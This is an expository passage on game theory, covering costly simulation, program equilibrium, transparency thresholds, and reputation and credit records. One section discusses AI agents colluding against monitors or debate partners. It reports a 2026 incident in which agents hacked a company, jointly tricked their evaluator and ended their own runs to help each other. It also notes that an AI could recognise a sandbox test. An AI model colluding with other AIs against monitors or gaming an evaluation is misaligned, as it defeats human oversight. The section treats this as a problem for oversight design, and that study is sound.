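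The effect of simulation is more predictable in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can never hurt the simulator or help the simulated player. For example, if Bob wins money whenever Alice fails to guess his number, she wants to know as much as possible about his choice, and he wants to keep it from her.

### A price between free and prohibitive

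When a partnership contains both dangers, the players may want checking a partner to be possible but expensive. Kovařík and colleagues combine the startup with a guessing game to construct an example. Alice and Bob can each walk out and get 0. If both stay, Bob chooses what they do.

He can start the joint project, which pays them 100 each if Alice is honest but lets her steal if she knows his password. Or he can make her guess a number he has picked from a huge range. She pays him 150 if she is wrong, and he pays her 150 if she is right.

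If looking is impossible, Bob prefers the guessing game, because he is almost certain to win it. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing. If looking is free, Alice would win the guessing game but also steal the project's profits, so Bob walks out and both again get nothing.

Now suppose that looking costs 101. In the guessing game, looking turns Alice's loss of 150 into a gain of 150, so it is worth 300 to her. In the project, it raises her payoff from 100 to 200, so it is worth only 100. Alice may therefore be willing to pay to look if she fears the guessing game, but not just to steal.

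If Bob picks the guessing game with probability *g*, Alice gains an average of 100(1 - *g*) + 300*g* by looking, which equals 101 when *g* is 1/200. (The paper prints 1/400, but its payoffs give 1/200.) Alice has to look a quarter of the time to keep Bob from choosing the guessing game more often. She pays before she knows what he has chosen, and she uses any password she finds.

Alice therefore robs Bob about a quarter of the time, even though she wouldn't have paid just to rob him. The paper's calculation counts a theft as leaving Bob with 0, so he still averages 75, while Alice averages nearly 99. Both do far better than they would if looking were free or impossible.

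With these payoffs, the arrangement works when looking costs Alice between 100 and 180. Below 100, she can recover the cost through stealing alone whenever Bob starts the project, and he can't earn anything on average. Above 180, looking is too expensive to protect her, and she walks out. The cost can deter Alice from looking in order to steal without deterring her from looking to protect herself only because protection is worth three times as much to her.

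Kovařík and colleagues note that making the guessing game riskier for Bob would, oddly, help him, because Alice wouldn't have to look as often to deter him. If he lost 450 instead of 150 whenever she guessed his number, she would need to look only 10% of the time, and his average would rise from 75 to 90.

### Older work on observed commitments

Long before anyone proposed running a partner's code, economists asked whether a commitment still helps when the other side may misread it or has to pay to see it. In their models, a leader moves first and a follower responds. Bobble is a leader because it fixes what the AI will do before Alice decides.

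In the simplest case, looking is free but unreliable. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. The same reasoning applies to the AI, Bobble. Suppose Alice always gets a free report on what Bobble will do, but the report is wrong 1% of the time. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice would dismiss any warning as an error and trust it anyway. But then Bobble could cheat without losing her trust, so in equilibrium it can't be certain to cooperate.

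The conclusion depends on the players not randomising. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) proved in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome of a perfectly visible commitment.

In the example with the 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the AI defects about once in 400 times. Alice trusts it after every favourable report and after about 16% of the warnings. She can ignore some warnings because the AI defects so rarely that four out of five warnings are false alarms. Both players average just under 25, so a slightly unreliable report barely lowers their payoffs.

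*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of Bagwell's prediction, using four versions of a similar game in which the quality of the follower's information varied. The test found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

In other models, checking a partner is accurate but costs money. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studied the same setting as pure-strategy simulation, according to the 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues. Várdy asked how much the ability to commit is worth to the leader, whereas Kovařík and colleagues ask whether both players can gain.

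A small fee for observing can be as harmful as a little noise. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small fee to observe the leader, both players get the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. This happens because nobody pays to observe a leader whose choice is predictable, as *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) explains.

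This seems to conflict with the Bobble example, where Alice pays to look five times out of six. The difference is that Bobble can be indifferent between cooperating and cheating, so Alice can learn something by looking. In one of Morgan and Várdy's standard examples, two firms choose how much to produce. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the leading firm has a single best quantity for any given chance that its rival will look, so it has no reason to randomise. The rival can work out the quantity without paying, and the leader does no better than if it had moved in secret.

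The results are consistent with each other. A firm that commits to a large output gains at its rival's expense, so the market isn't a generalised trust game. But the results do show that even when observation is cheap, a commitment is useful only if the leader is unpredictable enough to be worth observing.

Ordinary mistakes can provide that unpredictability. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value under quantal-response equilibrium, a model in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes err.

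*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which the follower can pay for a noisy signal of the other player's decision. It characterises all the payoffs that the resulting equilibria can produce and how these equilibria affect the players' welfare.

In Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower also chooses how precise a signal to buy. Pelosse proves that this game has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. In it, the leader earns more than in the standard contest, where the follower sees the leader's move for free.

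A player may also be able to pay only for a chance to learn the opponent's move. In Young and Belmonte (2020), *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, one player pays an oracle, which either reveals the opponent's move with perfect accuracy or gives no answer. A larger payment makes an answer more likely, and the opponent never learns how much the player paid. Young and Belmonte find that the outcome changes abruptly when the probability of an answer passes certain critical values.

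In Bobble's game, the critical value is 5/6. Suppose Alice trusts Bobble whenever the oracle is silent. Cheating then earns Bobble 150 times the chance of silence, which is less than the 25 it earns by cooperating if the chance of an answer is above 5/6. But Bobble can't see what Alice has paid. If it always cooperated, she would stop paying, and it would start cheating again.

Alice would therefore gain by letting Bobble see how often she checks, as long as it couldn't tell which deals she was checking. She might sign a public contract with the programmer for slightly more than five checks in every six deals, at 7 each. Bobble would then always cooperate, and Alice would average about 19.2 instead of 16.25, even though the programmer would never catch anyone.

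## When both sides can read each other

In the games so far, only one player could look. Looking in one direction achieves nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in which two players fail to cooperate although both would gain. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with Alice's first:

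| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns Alice 1 more than cooperating. She gets 3 instead of 2 if Bob cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if he defects. If she could see his choice, she would defect whatever she saw, and Bob would defect too. In the only Nash equilibrium, both get 0, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

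But if each player can read the other's strategy, cooperation can be stable even in a single game between strangers. This is probably the best argument for openness in game theory.

### Programs that read programs

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, though others had already written about programs that recognise their own copies. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

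The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit it, they get 2 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets 0 at best. He can't exploit her program, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out two drawbacks. Each program needs the other's full source code, and the players have to coordinate on exactly the same program. If Bob's programmer writes the same rule slightly differently, the two programs defect against each other.

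DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a more flexible program from a 2022 paper by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, and no opponent can get more than 2.

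Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress in which neither finds a proof and both defect.

If a short enough proof of the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and both programs will find it and cooperate as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

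### Simulations inside simulations

A program could simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end. One solution is for each program to cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise copy what the other does in the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues study a different solution, in which both players watch the same simulation of their game.

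With a single simulation, both players defect, because anyone who has watched it knows that they are in the real game, where nobody will react to what they do. Kovařík and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device fails to run another simulation. The players at the lowest level act first, and each pair above them sees everything that happened below.

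Now the players can't tell whether they are real. They care only about the real payoffs, but what they do in a simulation influences the players above them. Suppose each player cooperates unless someone has defected at a lower level. A player who defects gains only if the current game is the real one, and the chance of that is 1%. Otherwise, the players above see the defection and defect too. With the payoffs in the table, defecting earns 0.03 on average and cooperating earns 2. Defecting would earn more only if the device refused more than two-thirds of the time.

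Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly without a fixed end, so it also allows the unfair agreements possible in repeated games. For example, Alice could threaten to defect unless Bob lets her exploit him whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. She would average about 2.1 and he about 1.7, which he would accept because he would otherwise get 0.

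### How little the players need to see

Both methods seem to require players to be completely open to each other. In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) proves that such openness is impossible if players can respond to what they see in any way they like.

Suppose there are only two strategies. A player could respond to them in four ways: cooperate with both, with neither, with only the first or with only the second. Each of these is itself a strategy, so there are four strategies, not two. But there are sixteen ways to respond to four strategies, and the list keeps growing. Even an infinite list can't be complete. One can always define a new strategy that responds to each strategy on the list with the action that strategy doesn't take against itself, so the new strategy differs from all of them.

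Program games avoid this problem by allowing only strategies that someone can write as a program. Wärneryd instead limits what the players see. In one of his examples, each player learns only which of two groups the other's strategy belongs to. The first group contains the strategies that cooperate with members of the first group, and the second contains the rest.

Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate with the first group and defect against the second. If Bob switches to another strategy in the first group, nothing changes. If he switches to one in the second group, Alice defects against him. So neither can gain by switching, even though neither can tell whether the other would cooperate with everyone or only with other cooperators. Each needs to know only how the other treats a cooperator, so the rest of the strategy can, in principle, stay private.

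Wärneryd shows that this kind of limited observation can support a wide range of outcomes in any two-player game with a finite number of actions. If a feasible outcome gives each player more than the other could limit them to, one can design the groups so that some equilibrium comes as close to it as desired. As with the nested simulations, these outcomes can be very unequal.

Wärneryd doubts that the idea applies to people, though. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people would become conditional cooperators and let others see it, and the economist Robert Frank argued that evolution favoured physical signs that reliably reveal a person's character. Wärneryd objects that people who could describe their strategies would have a reason to lie, and that physical signs would attract imitators. For example, if every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green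 beard would do better than any of them.

### Leaks that support cooperation

People may cooperate just because they believe that others can partly read them. *Translucent Players* (2014) uses this idea, which builds on work by Halpern and Pass, to explain cooperation in experiments. Standard theory treats players as opaque, so if Alice changes her mind, Bob's behaviour stays the same. If Alice is translucent, she expects that Bob may notice the change and react to it.

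Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate, but that if she decided to defect, he would notice with probability *p* and defect too. Defecting would earn her 3(1 - *p*) on average. If *p* is above 1/3, that is less than the 2 she would get for cooperating. Her belief that Bob might notice may be reasonable in everyday life, because people reveal their intentions without meaning to. It is arguably unreasonable in an anonymous experiment over computers, but participants may carry it over from everyday life.

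This can't explain every outcome. A later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), notes that one player cooperating while the other defects isn't an equilibrium even between translucent players. The cooperator gets -1 but would get at least 0 by defecting, whether or not the other player noticed. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium for translucent players.

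The same arithmetic applies if the leaks are real. Suppose each program has a one-in-three chance of reading the other, and cooperates unless it sees that the other is not a copy of itself. Anyone who submits a defector gets 3 two-thirds of the time, which is no better on average than cooperating. Matsui (1989) studied repeated two-player games with some probability of espionage and reached the conclusion in his title, *Information leakage forces cooperation*. In the Joint Project game, by contrast, Bob could tolerate leaks but never gained from them.

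### Cooperation under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens between the two extremes, where programs know something about each other but not everything. They use eight programs:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program would do to DefectBot |
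| OBot | Cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with the rest if they would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect |

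They first worked out what each pair of programs does when both can read the other's full code, and checked the proofs by computer. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which everyone cooperates. In all of these, both players submit DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time. For example, each player can submit CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot the rest. A defector would then get 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from DupocBot. Its average of 2 is no more than it would get by cooperating, so including DupocBot removes the incentive to exploit CooperateBot.

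To see which equilibrium was likely to emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. When they added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, 97.5% of the populations still did.

In the next experiment, a program receives a list of probabilities instead of its opponent's code. The list gives the chance that the opponent is each of the eight programs, with higher probabilities for those that resemble the real opponent. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways, by comparing the programs' behavior and by comparing their code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes on average, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally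 likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

The programs also differ from the originals in how cautious they are. At a caution level of 80%, a program cooperates only if it calculates at least an 80% chance that it would cooperate with its opponent if it could identify that opponent. DupocBot can now be exploited, because an opponent that is probably cooperative may still be a defector.

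Full cooperation appears abruptly. At 80% caution, with resemblance based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation exists and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold rises with caution, and at 100% caution the programs need to know exactly who their opponent is:

| Caution | Transparency needed, by behaviour | Transparency needed, by code |
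|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, the populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. When resemblance was based on behaviour, there were three narrow exceptions: at a transparency of 0.03 with 70% caution, from 0.13 to 0.15 with 80%, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with 90%. In these cases, the populations never settled but kept cycling among four programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. When two programs met, they cooperated with each other about 20% of the time.

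The sharp thresholds and the results in the table assume that DupocBot can't prove, within its limit on proof length, that another search for a proof fails. Its behavior against DBot and EBot depends on whether it can, and logicians don't know whether such short proofs exist. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears over some ranges of low transparency, then disappears and returns as transparency increases.

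The experiment shows that a moderate amount of information can be enough for cooperation, at least among these programs. It doesn't show how much information real AI agents would need, because the numbers depend on the eight programs, the payoffs and how the researchers blurred the programs' identities. The populations also started with plenty of conditional cooperators, so the experiment doesn't show how such cooperators would become common in the first place. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to behave similarly, but they didn't test any and acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such models. They also leave open whether more transparency always supports at least as much cooperation.

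Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about the kind of information that helps. If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other observes, the players can reach only the outcomes that are already equilibria when neither can read the other's program. This leaves aside equilibria in which they choose programs at random. So even a lot of information is useless if it doesn't reveal how a program will act. Tests have this problem if an agent can recognise them, as the AI in the Bobble example might recognise the sandbox.

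### Well-meaning programs that defect

Reading each other can also prevent cooperation. CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default, but two copies of CupodBot defect against each other and get 0 each. If there is a short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot will find it and defect, so Löb's theorem applies again, this time to a prediction of defection.

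CupodBot does even worse against DupocBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this pairing as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the proof system treats the two actions alike, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects, which earns it 3 and leaves CupodBot with -1.

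Another program from the 2022 paper defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Critch and his co-authors thought that this program would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone. Once it has found a proof and defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is true simply because it doesn't cooperate. The prediction is again self-fulfilling, regardless of what the opponent does.

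These programs have no secrets, and each reads its opponent's code correctly. But when each program's action depends on a prediction of the other's, more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling, and the wording of the rule determines which one the programs act on. A rule that sounds kind may therefore not lead to cooperation, so anyone who relies on mutual openness has to check how the rules interact.

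### Why the password game is different

In the Joint Project game, Alice's ability to read Bob's code kept the business from starting, because learning the password would turn an almost certain jail sentence into an extra 100 for her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice gains 1 by defecting whatever Bob does, so learning his choice doesn't make defecting more profitable.

Bob also couldn't look at Alice's strategy. Suppose they play the startup as a program game instead. Alice's program can read his password, but his program can read hers too, and accepts only if it can prove that hers will leave the account alone. If Alice submits a program that steals from the account, Bob's program refuses and she gets 0. If she submits one that leaves the account alone, his program accepts and they both get 100. She therefore chooses not to steal, even though the password is no longer secret.

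Here Alice has to fix how she will respond before she learns anything. In the original model, Bob couldn't hold her to a promise, but a program he can read binds her as long as it controls what happens. If Alice can copy the password from Bob's code and enter it at the bank herself, proving that her program is honest doesn't protect him, because she can change what she does without changing what he sees, as in the theorem by Duclaux and colleagues.

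So a partnership can break down when only one side can read the other, even if letting both sides read each other would save it. Bob can reveal just part of his information, but if he shows Alice something she could use against him, he needs to see enough of her strategy to know that she won't.

### When cooperation is the problem

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is good for the two players, but not necessarily for anyone else. In the story that gave the game its name, the players are suspects, and cooperating means keeping quiet about a crime. The police keep them in separate cells because they want each to inform on the other.

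Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI agents in a similar position. Developers may have two systems debate each other so that each exposes the other's mistakes, or have one system monitor another and report bad behaviour. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, they are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on them. Everything that makes cooperation easier in the earlier examples then becomes a risk, as it would in a cartel.

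The researchers motivate their work with reports on the 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others, even though this seemed to go against their own interests. The example shows that agents can work together against an evaluation, but not that they did so because they could read each other.

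If transparency makes collusion easier, developers could limit what agents learn about each other, but the thresholds in the experiment suggest that this may be hard. At 50% caution, with resemblance based on code, full cooperation requires a transparency of only 0.07, or about a fifth of a bit. Just knowing that another agent belongs to the same model family might reveal more than that. Staying below the threshold isn't a complete safeguard either, because agents still cooperated occasionally in the three narrow exceptions.

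Hiding the monitor is a more promising approach. Suppose the monitor can read the agent it is checking, but the agent learns nothing about the monitor. The agent can't make its silence depend on the monitor's, so the monitor loses nothing by reporting the agent. A stronger version of the theorem by Duclaux and colleagues implies that in this case, if neither side randomises its choice of program, the monitor always does what is best for it given the agent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means reporting, and the agent then does best by reporting too. Developers can therefore keep the openness they need for oversight and remove only the part that would let the agents make a deal.

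This works only if the monitor does better by reporting. If the monitor and the agent want the same outcome, the monitor will keep quiet without a deal, so hiding it from the agent will make no difference.

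## Hidden character and incomplete records in repeated trust

In most of the games so far, Alice and Bob met only once, so Bob had no future loans to protect. Now suppose he borrows in several rounds, each time from a new lender who can see how he treated the earlier ones. As in the original loan, he and the lender gain 20 each if he repays, and if he defaults, he gains 100 and the lender loses 100.

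A public record doesn't keep the borrower honest if everyone knows how many rounds there will be and that he cares only about money. In the last round he has no later lender to impress, so he would default, and the last lender turns him down. Repaying in the second-to-last round therefore can't win him another loan, so he would default then too. The same reasoning rules out every earlier loan.

Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little uncertainty about a player's type can stop this unravelling. In their main example, a chain store faces one potential competitor after another. Fighting costs a weak store money, so if everyone knows that the store is weak, it gives way every time. But if there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, even a weak store will fight at first to keep later competitors away. The same argument applies to loans.

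### A selfish borrower who repays

Suppose Bob will ask for two loans, and lenders think there is a 75% chance that he is honest and always repays, and a 25% chance that he is selfish. If he wanted only one loan, lenders would refuse, because they need at least a 5/6 (83.3%) chance that he is honest.

A selfish Bob is sure to default on the second loan, so the second lender also has to be 83.3% confident that he is honest. If a selfish Bob always repaid the first loan, she would learn nothing from the repayment and would turn him down. If a selfish Bob never repaid it, a repayment would prove that Bob was honest, so a selfish Bob would do better to repay the first loan and default on the second. He therefore has to randomise between repaying the first loan and defaulting on it.

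In equilibrium, a selfish Bob repays the first loan 60% of the time. The first lender therefore has a 75% + 25% × 60% = 90% chance of being repaid, so she lends. If Bob repays, the chance that he is honest rises to 75/90, or 5/6. At that probability, the second lender is indifferent between lending and not lending, and she lends 80% of the time. This makes a selfish Bob indifferent between defaulting on the first loan, which gives him 100 now, and repaying it, which gives him 20 now and an 80% chance of 100 later.

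The first lender needs less confidence in Bob when more rounds will follow. While a selfish Bob is randomising, an indifferent lender expects repayment with probability 5/6, so each repayment multiplies the belief that Bob is honest by 6/5. If Bob keeps repaying, a belief that starts at (5/6)ⁿ therefore reaches 5/6 by the start of the last of *n* rounds.

| Number of rounds | Belief in Bob's honesty needed for the first loan |
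|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.4% |

Kreps and Wilson derive the same formula for the chain store, with a competitor's break-even probability in place of 5/6. If this probability is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store enjoys fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten rounds remain. They prove that, apart from special cases, this is the only equilibrium with plausible beliefs. Beliefs are plausible here if fighting never makes the store look weaker.

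This works only if the players care enough about the future. By repaying, Bob gives up 80 now for the chance of gaining 100 later. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak store that cares too little about future profits gives way to the first competitor that enters.

### Who gains when character is secret

If Bob's type were public, lenders would always trust him if he was honest and never if he was selfish. In the example with two loans, secrecy is worse for everyone except a selfish Bob, who gets 100 instead of nothing. An honest Bob gets 36 on average instead of 40, because the second lender sometimes turns him down. The two lenders average 8 and 0 instead of 15 each. Secrecy changes who gets the money but not the average total, which is 60 either way.

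In a longer series, secrecy can create value. Suppose there are 30 rounds and only a 20% chance that Bob is honest. A selfish Bob then always repays the first 21 loans. He may default in the 22nd round, and from the 23rd on, each lender has a 20% chance of refusing Bob even if he has repaid every loan. After one refusal, nobody lends to him again, because the next lender has learned nothing new about him but needs more confidence than the last one did.

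| Average payoff | Type secret | Type public |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Bob | 507 | 600 |
| Selfish Bob | 520 | 0 |
| Each of the first 21 lenders | 20 | 4 |
| The 22nd lender | 3 | 4 |
| Each of the last 8 lenders | 0 | 4 |

The players earn about 940 in total if Bob's type is secret and 240 if it is public, averaged over his two possible types. Most lenders gain from the secrecy, because they have an 80% chance of meeting a selfish borrower who repays them only to protect his reputation. The honest borrower is worse off towards the end, when lenders can no longer tell whether his good record shows that he is honest.

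In the chain-store game, by contrast, secrecy hurts the uninformed players. A weak store imitates one that fights, so competitors stay out of markets they could have entered profitably. Hidden character therefore helps uninformed players only if the type worth imitating treats them well.

Kreps and Wilson also study a case where a single competitor may enter repeatedly and neither side knows whether the other is tough. Each side can then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both lose money in the meantime.

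They point out that the secret can be very small. Every competitor may know that the store is weak, but as long as they aren't sure that the others know it too, the store still has a reputation to protect. They also suspect that one could get almost any prediction from such a model by choosing a suitable initial doubt. For example, if lenders thought that Bob might be someone who repaid only on Tuesdays, a selfish Bob might have a reason to do the same. The theory can be used to work out how a given doubt affects behaviour, but not which doubts people actually have.

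### Reputation in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) controlled this doubt by assigning the borrowers' types. In their lending game, one borrower faced lenders in eight successive rounds. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters gave others payoffs that made repaying more profitable. Lenders knew how common these honest borrowers were.

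*Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt, 1994) gives the payoffs for a version in which 33% of borrowers were honest. Lenders got 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted and got 10 if they refused to lend. Selfish borrowers got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 if they received no loan. In the last round, a lender should therefore lend only if she is at least 78.6% (11/14) sure that the borrower is honest.

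With these numbers, selfish borrowers should always repay in the first three rounds and start to default in the fourth. After many repetitions of the eight-round game, Camerer and Weigelt found that people played roughly as the theory predicted, except that borrowers repaid later into the game and more often than it predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explain this by a "homemade" belief that a further 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay, whatever payoffs the experimenters had given them. If lenders added this to the 33%, the first defaults should come in the sixth round.

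The explanation is plausible, since most trustees in the experiments by Dunning and colleagues honoured strangers' trust without any reputation at stake. But almost any excess honesty could be explained by assuming a homemade belief of the right size, so the explanation needs testing on new data.

Ochs and Neral (1992) ran such a test in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. They got similar results with the original payoffs, then changed the borrowers' payoffs. In theory, in the rounds where both sides randomise, lenders lend just often enough to keep a selfish borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If defaulting paid him 250 instead of 150, they should therefore lend to him more often after a repayment, 79% of the time instead of 64%, even though he would be more tempted to cheat.

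Ochs and Neral found that behaviour responded systematically to the change in payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade beliefs couldn't explain this, and the size of the belief that Camerer and Weigelt had estimated didn't fit the new data. Schmidt later compared several modified versions of the theory with data from earlier experiments. Some fitted well, but the size of the modification they needed varied between experimental designs.

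The experiments therefore support the broad pattern that selfish borrowers build a reputation early and use it up late. They give much less support to the exact probabilities, so the payoffs in the 30-round example illustrate the incentives but do not forecast what players would earn.

### Records that expire

Bob's lenders could see everything he had ever done, but real records are often less complete. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note in *Memory and Markets* that credit and online markets often erase information about participants after some time.

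In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) ask whether trust can survive in a large society where strangers meet at random and defaults stay on record for a limited time. They find that trust can break down when lenders know too much about the defaults still on record.

Suppose all borrowers are selfish but patient, and the game has no last round. A default stays on record for five rounds, during which lenders are supposed to refuse the borrower. Defaulting gains him 80 more than repaying, but he then misses five loans worth 20 each, so he does better by repaying.

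Now suppose lenders can see the exact date of each default. A borrower whose record will be clean in the next round asks for a loan. If he repays it, he gets his clean record, and if he defaults, he has to wait another five rounds. A borrower with no defaults faces the same choice and repays, so he will repay too. The lender can earn 20 by lending to him despite the punishment, so she has no reason to refuse.

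If every lender reasons this way, the punishment lasts only four rounds. The same argument then applies to a borrower with two rounds left on his record, which shortens the punishment to three rounds. At that point a borrower gains 80 by defaulting and loses 60, so borrowers with clean records start to default as well. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that with exact records of limited length, no "purifiable" equilibrium can sustain trust. An equilibrium is purifiable if it survives small random changes to each player's payoffs that the other players can't see.

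Less detailed records solve the problem. Suppose lenders can see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last five rounds, and not when. A borrower who defaulted in the previous round has little reason to repay a new loan, because he faces four more rounds without credit even if he does. A second default would add only one more, a loss of 20. If borrowers are even slightly impatient, only defaulters in their last round without credit would repay.

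If a few borrowers default by accident in each round, about one in five defaulters is in this last round of punishment. A lender who can't tell which defaulters these are would have a 20% chance of being repaid. She needs at least 83.3% to lend, so she refuses them all, and the punishment again lasts the full five rounds.

Each lender would like to know the hidden date of a borrower's default, but if all lenders knew it, none could safely lend to anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas describe the effect of hiding it as adverse selection, in which the people who want a deal are mostly bad risks. This usually damages a market, but here it keeps the punishment for default credible.

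*The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017), an earlier version about credit markets, adds that it can help if defaulters sometimes get a loan. Those likely to default again do so and restart their five rounds, which makes defaulters riskier as a group and lenders more willing to refuse them loans. Borrowers then have to lose less from a default for the system to work.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, a seller's quality changes over time and buyers leave feedback. If average quality is low, unlimited records always cause the market to break down eventually. Any seller may turn bad at some point and get a bad review. After that, buyers have no reason to think he is better than average, and an average seller isn't good enough to buy from. Since nobody buys from him, he can't show that he has improved.

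Deleting records at the right time can keep such a market going. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that it works best to delete positive records soon and keep negative ones for a long but limited time. This is probably because good sellers whose records are deleted join the sellers with no record and raise that group's average quality, while long-lasting negative records keep bad sellers out of it. Buyers can then risk buying from a seller they know nothing about.

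### When records contain mistakes

Records can also be wrong. In Schmidt's example, a creditor is waiting for a cheque. The debtor may have decided not to pay, she may have forgotten, or the cheque may have got lost in the post. In his version of the lending game, every action has a small chance of going wrong, and nobody can tell an accident from a choice. A single default therefore doesn't prove that a borrower is selfish, so a reliable debtor may get a reminder where another would hear from a collection agency.

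This forgiveness would let a selfish borrower default safely if lenders fully expected repayment, as in Bagwell's argument about noisy observation. Schmidt proves that, as a result, a selfish borrower can try to repay with probability one in the second-to-last round only in a special case.

Mistakes also hurt honest people. Suppose Alice invests with Bob every month, with no fixed end. Bob is selfish but patient. Each month, he and Alice each earn 20 if he is honest, but he earns 100 if he cheats. She can't see whether he has cheated, but they both get a statement that flags a problem 90% of the time if he has and 10% of the time if he hasn't. Her only way to punish him is to leave for good.

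Cheating earns Bob an extra 80 and raises the chance of a flag by 80 percentage points, so each flag has to cost him 100 on average to deter him. If her business is worth more than 100 to him, she can leave after only some of the flags. But an honest Bob also gets a flag one month in ten, which costs him an average of 10 a month, half of what he earns. More patience doesn't reduce this cost, because the average penalty per flag still has to be 100.

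More accurate statements reduce the cost. Cutting both error rates from 10% to 5% lowers it from 10 a month to 4.4. If both rates rise above one in six, the cost exceeds the 20 that Bob earns, and the arrangement collapses.

There is a general reason to expect better public information to help in repeated games like this one. If two players can cooperate using a rough record, they can usually cooperate using a precise one by agreeing to disregard some of the information in it. For example, they can toss a coin in public to decide whether to ignore a flag. The added precision therefore need not leave them worse off, and it may help them.

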